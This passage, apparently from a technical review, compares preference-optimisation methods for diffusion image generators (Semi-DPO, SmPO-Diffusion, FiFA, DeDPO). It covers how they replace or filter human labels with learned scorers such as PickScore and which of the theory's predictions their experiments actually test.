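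Semi-DPO's filter can remove these opposing votes. If all five scorers favour the same kind of image in 100 similar pairs and people agree with them in 73, the filter keeps those 73 labels and discards the other 27. The 73% preference becomes unanimous, and the fitted gap can grow without limit. FiFA's filter avoids this because it does not depend on which image the person chose. Relabelling adds no human judgments and reinforces gaps the generator has already learned. The higher scores may well reflect better images, but they are not evidence that the method recovers the reward behind people's choices more accurately.

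### Replacing human labels with a scorer's

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) rely most heavily on a scorer in *Smoothed Preference Optimization via ReNoise Inversion for Aligning Diffusion Models*. Their method, SmPO-Diffusion, trains on the same 851,293 pairs, but the image with the higher PickScore is the winner. The rescaled difference in PickScore gives a probability $s$ that people would prefer the winner, and the loss multiplies the implicit reward gap by $10(2s-1)$. The method also uses noisy images found by inversion instead of adding random forward noise.

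When two images are equally good, the loss approaches $\log 2$, not zero as Lu and colleagues say. Its gradient vanishes, so the pair does not affect training. For any $s$ above 50%, the loss still falls as the gap widens. The smoothing therefore controls how strongly a pair affects training without setting a finite target for the gap.

They added the changes one at a time on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The median PickScore rose from 21.29 with Diffusion-DPO to 21.87 with the improved noisy images and 22.08 with the smoothed labels, so most of the gain came from the noisy images. The last step also combined smoothing with new labels from PickScore, the same scorer used to measure the gain, but results on four other scorers improved too. Training SDXL took 151 GPU hours, compared with 976 for Diffusion-DPO.

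PickScore's labels would be "equivalent to cleaned data", as Lu and colleagues call them, if PickScore disagreed with human labels only where those were mistaken. But a scorer also has biases of its own. When the researchers used the aesthetic predictor instead, the images had the highest aesthetic score of the five versions but the lowest CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches its prompt.

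An appendix to FiFA gives a loss that does set a finite target for the implicit reward gap. It is the label-smoothing loss, but instead of one flip rate for all pairs, it uses PickScore's estimate of the probability that people would prefer the recorded loser. The loss is lowest when the implicit reward gap equals PickScore's gap, suitably scaled. Swapping the winner and loser leaves the loss unchanged, so the human label has no effect. For a generator whose image probabilities are known, the proof behind DPO then applies with PickScore as the reward. This is two-stage training with DPO in place of reinforcement learning, so PickScore's errors carry over to the generator.

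### How much of the reward model has returned

None of these methods runs reinforcement learning on a reward model, and several descriptions emphasise this. Liu, Li and colleagues, for example, say that Semi-DPO needs no explicit reward models "during training", which is accurate because the five scorers are used before training. The table shows where each method uses a learned judge.

| Method | Human labels in the loss | Use of other learned models |
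|---|---|---|
| Adaptive-DPO | all, with unequal weights | none |
| DeDPO | 1,250 | Qwen2.5-VL labels pairs; PickScore selects them in the main test |
| FiFA | 5,000 | PickScore selects pairs; a language model rates prompts |
| Semi-DPO | about 177,000 | five scorers decide which human labels to keep |
| SmPO-Diffusion | none | PickScore labels and weights every pair |

DeDPO on randomly chosen pairs comes closest to using a learned judge without adopting its preferences, because the human labels cancel the judge's bias on average. ToPO, the method of Xu and colleagues, doesn't use outside scorers.

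Using scorers again weakens the practical case for skipping the reward model. PickScore takes little compute to train and can clean a dataset that would otherwise slow down the generator's training, which takes much more. Developers who use it this way still avoid reinforcement learning, but they have to find and correct the scorer's biases.

### Which predictions the experiments test

The experiments support the theory's broad account of label errors. Randomly flipped labels weaken training by roughly the expected amount, while labels with systematic errors need to be compared with human labels. The decline on larger datasets is harder to interpret because the number of pairs and their quality changed together.

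The claim that DPO needs more comparisons than a reward model remains untested for images. Testing it would require fitting a reward model to the same 1,250 human labels and training a generator on its scores, which none of these studies did. They also don't report how far each generator moved from the reference model.

Two studies give partial evidence about the implicit reward. Yang, Kim and colleagues found that it ranked training pairs correctly more often with FiFA's data than with the full dataset, but FiFA selects pairs that are easy to rank. In Pham and colleagues' test of self-labelling, the generator's rankings matched human labels on 95% of the pairs whose labels it had not seen. Kang and colleagues measured at most 60% on random validation pairs, but the pairs in Pham and colleagues' test had also been selected, by PickScore. These results show only how often the implicit reward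 ranks two images in the right order, not whether it gets the size of the gap between them right.

Measuring how well a method recovers reward gaps requires a known reward. *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (2025) runs a simple test with language models, in which the shortest of ten words is always preferred to the longest and up to half of the 10 to 100 labelled pairs are swapped. Its method was more accurate than every alternative, but the test has no finite reward gap to recover because the underlying preference rule has no exceptions. For images, one could treat a scorer as the true reward, draw labels at Bradley-Terry rates, flip a known share of them and compare the trained generator's implicit reward gaps with the scorer's. None of the image studies covered here ran such a test.
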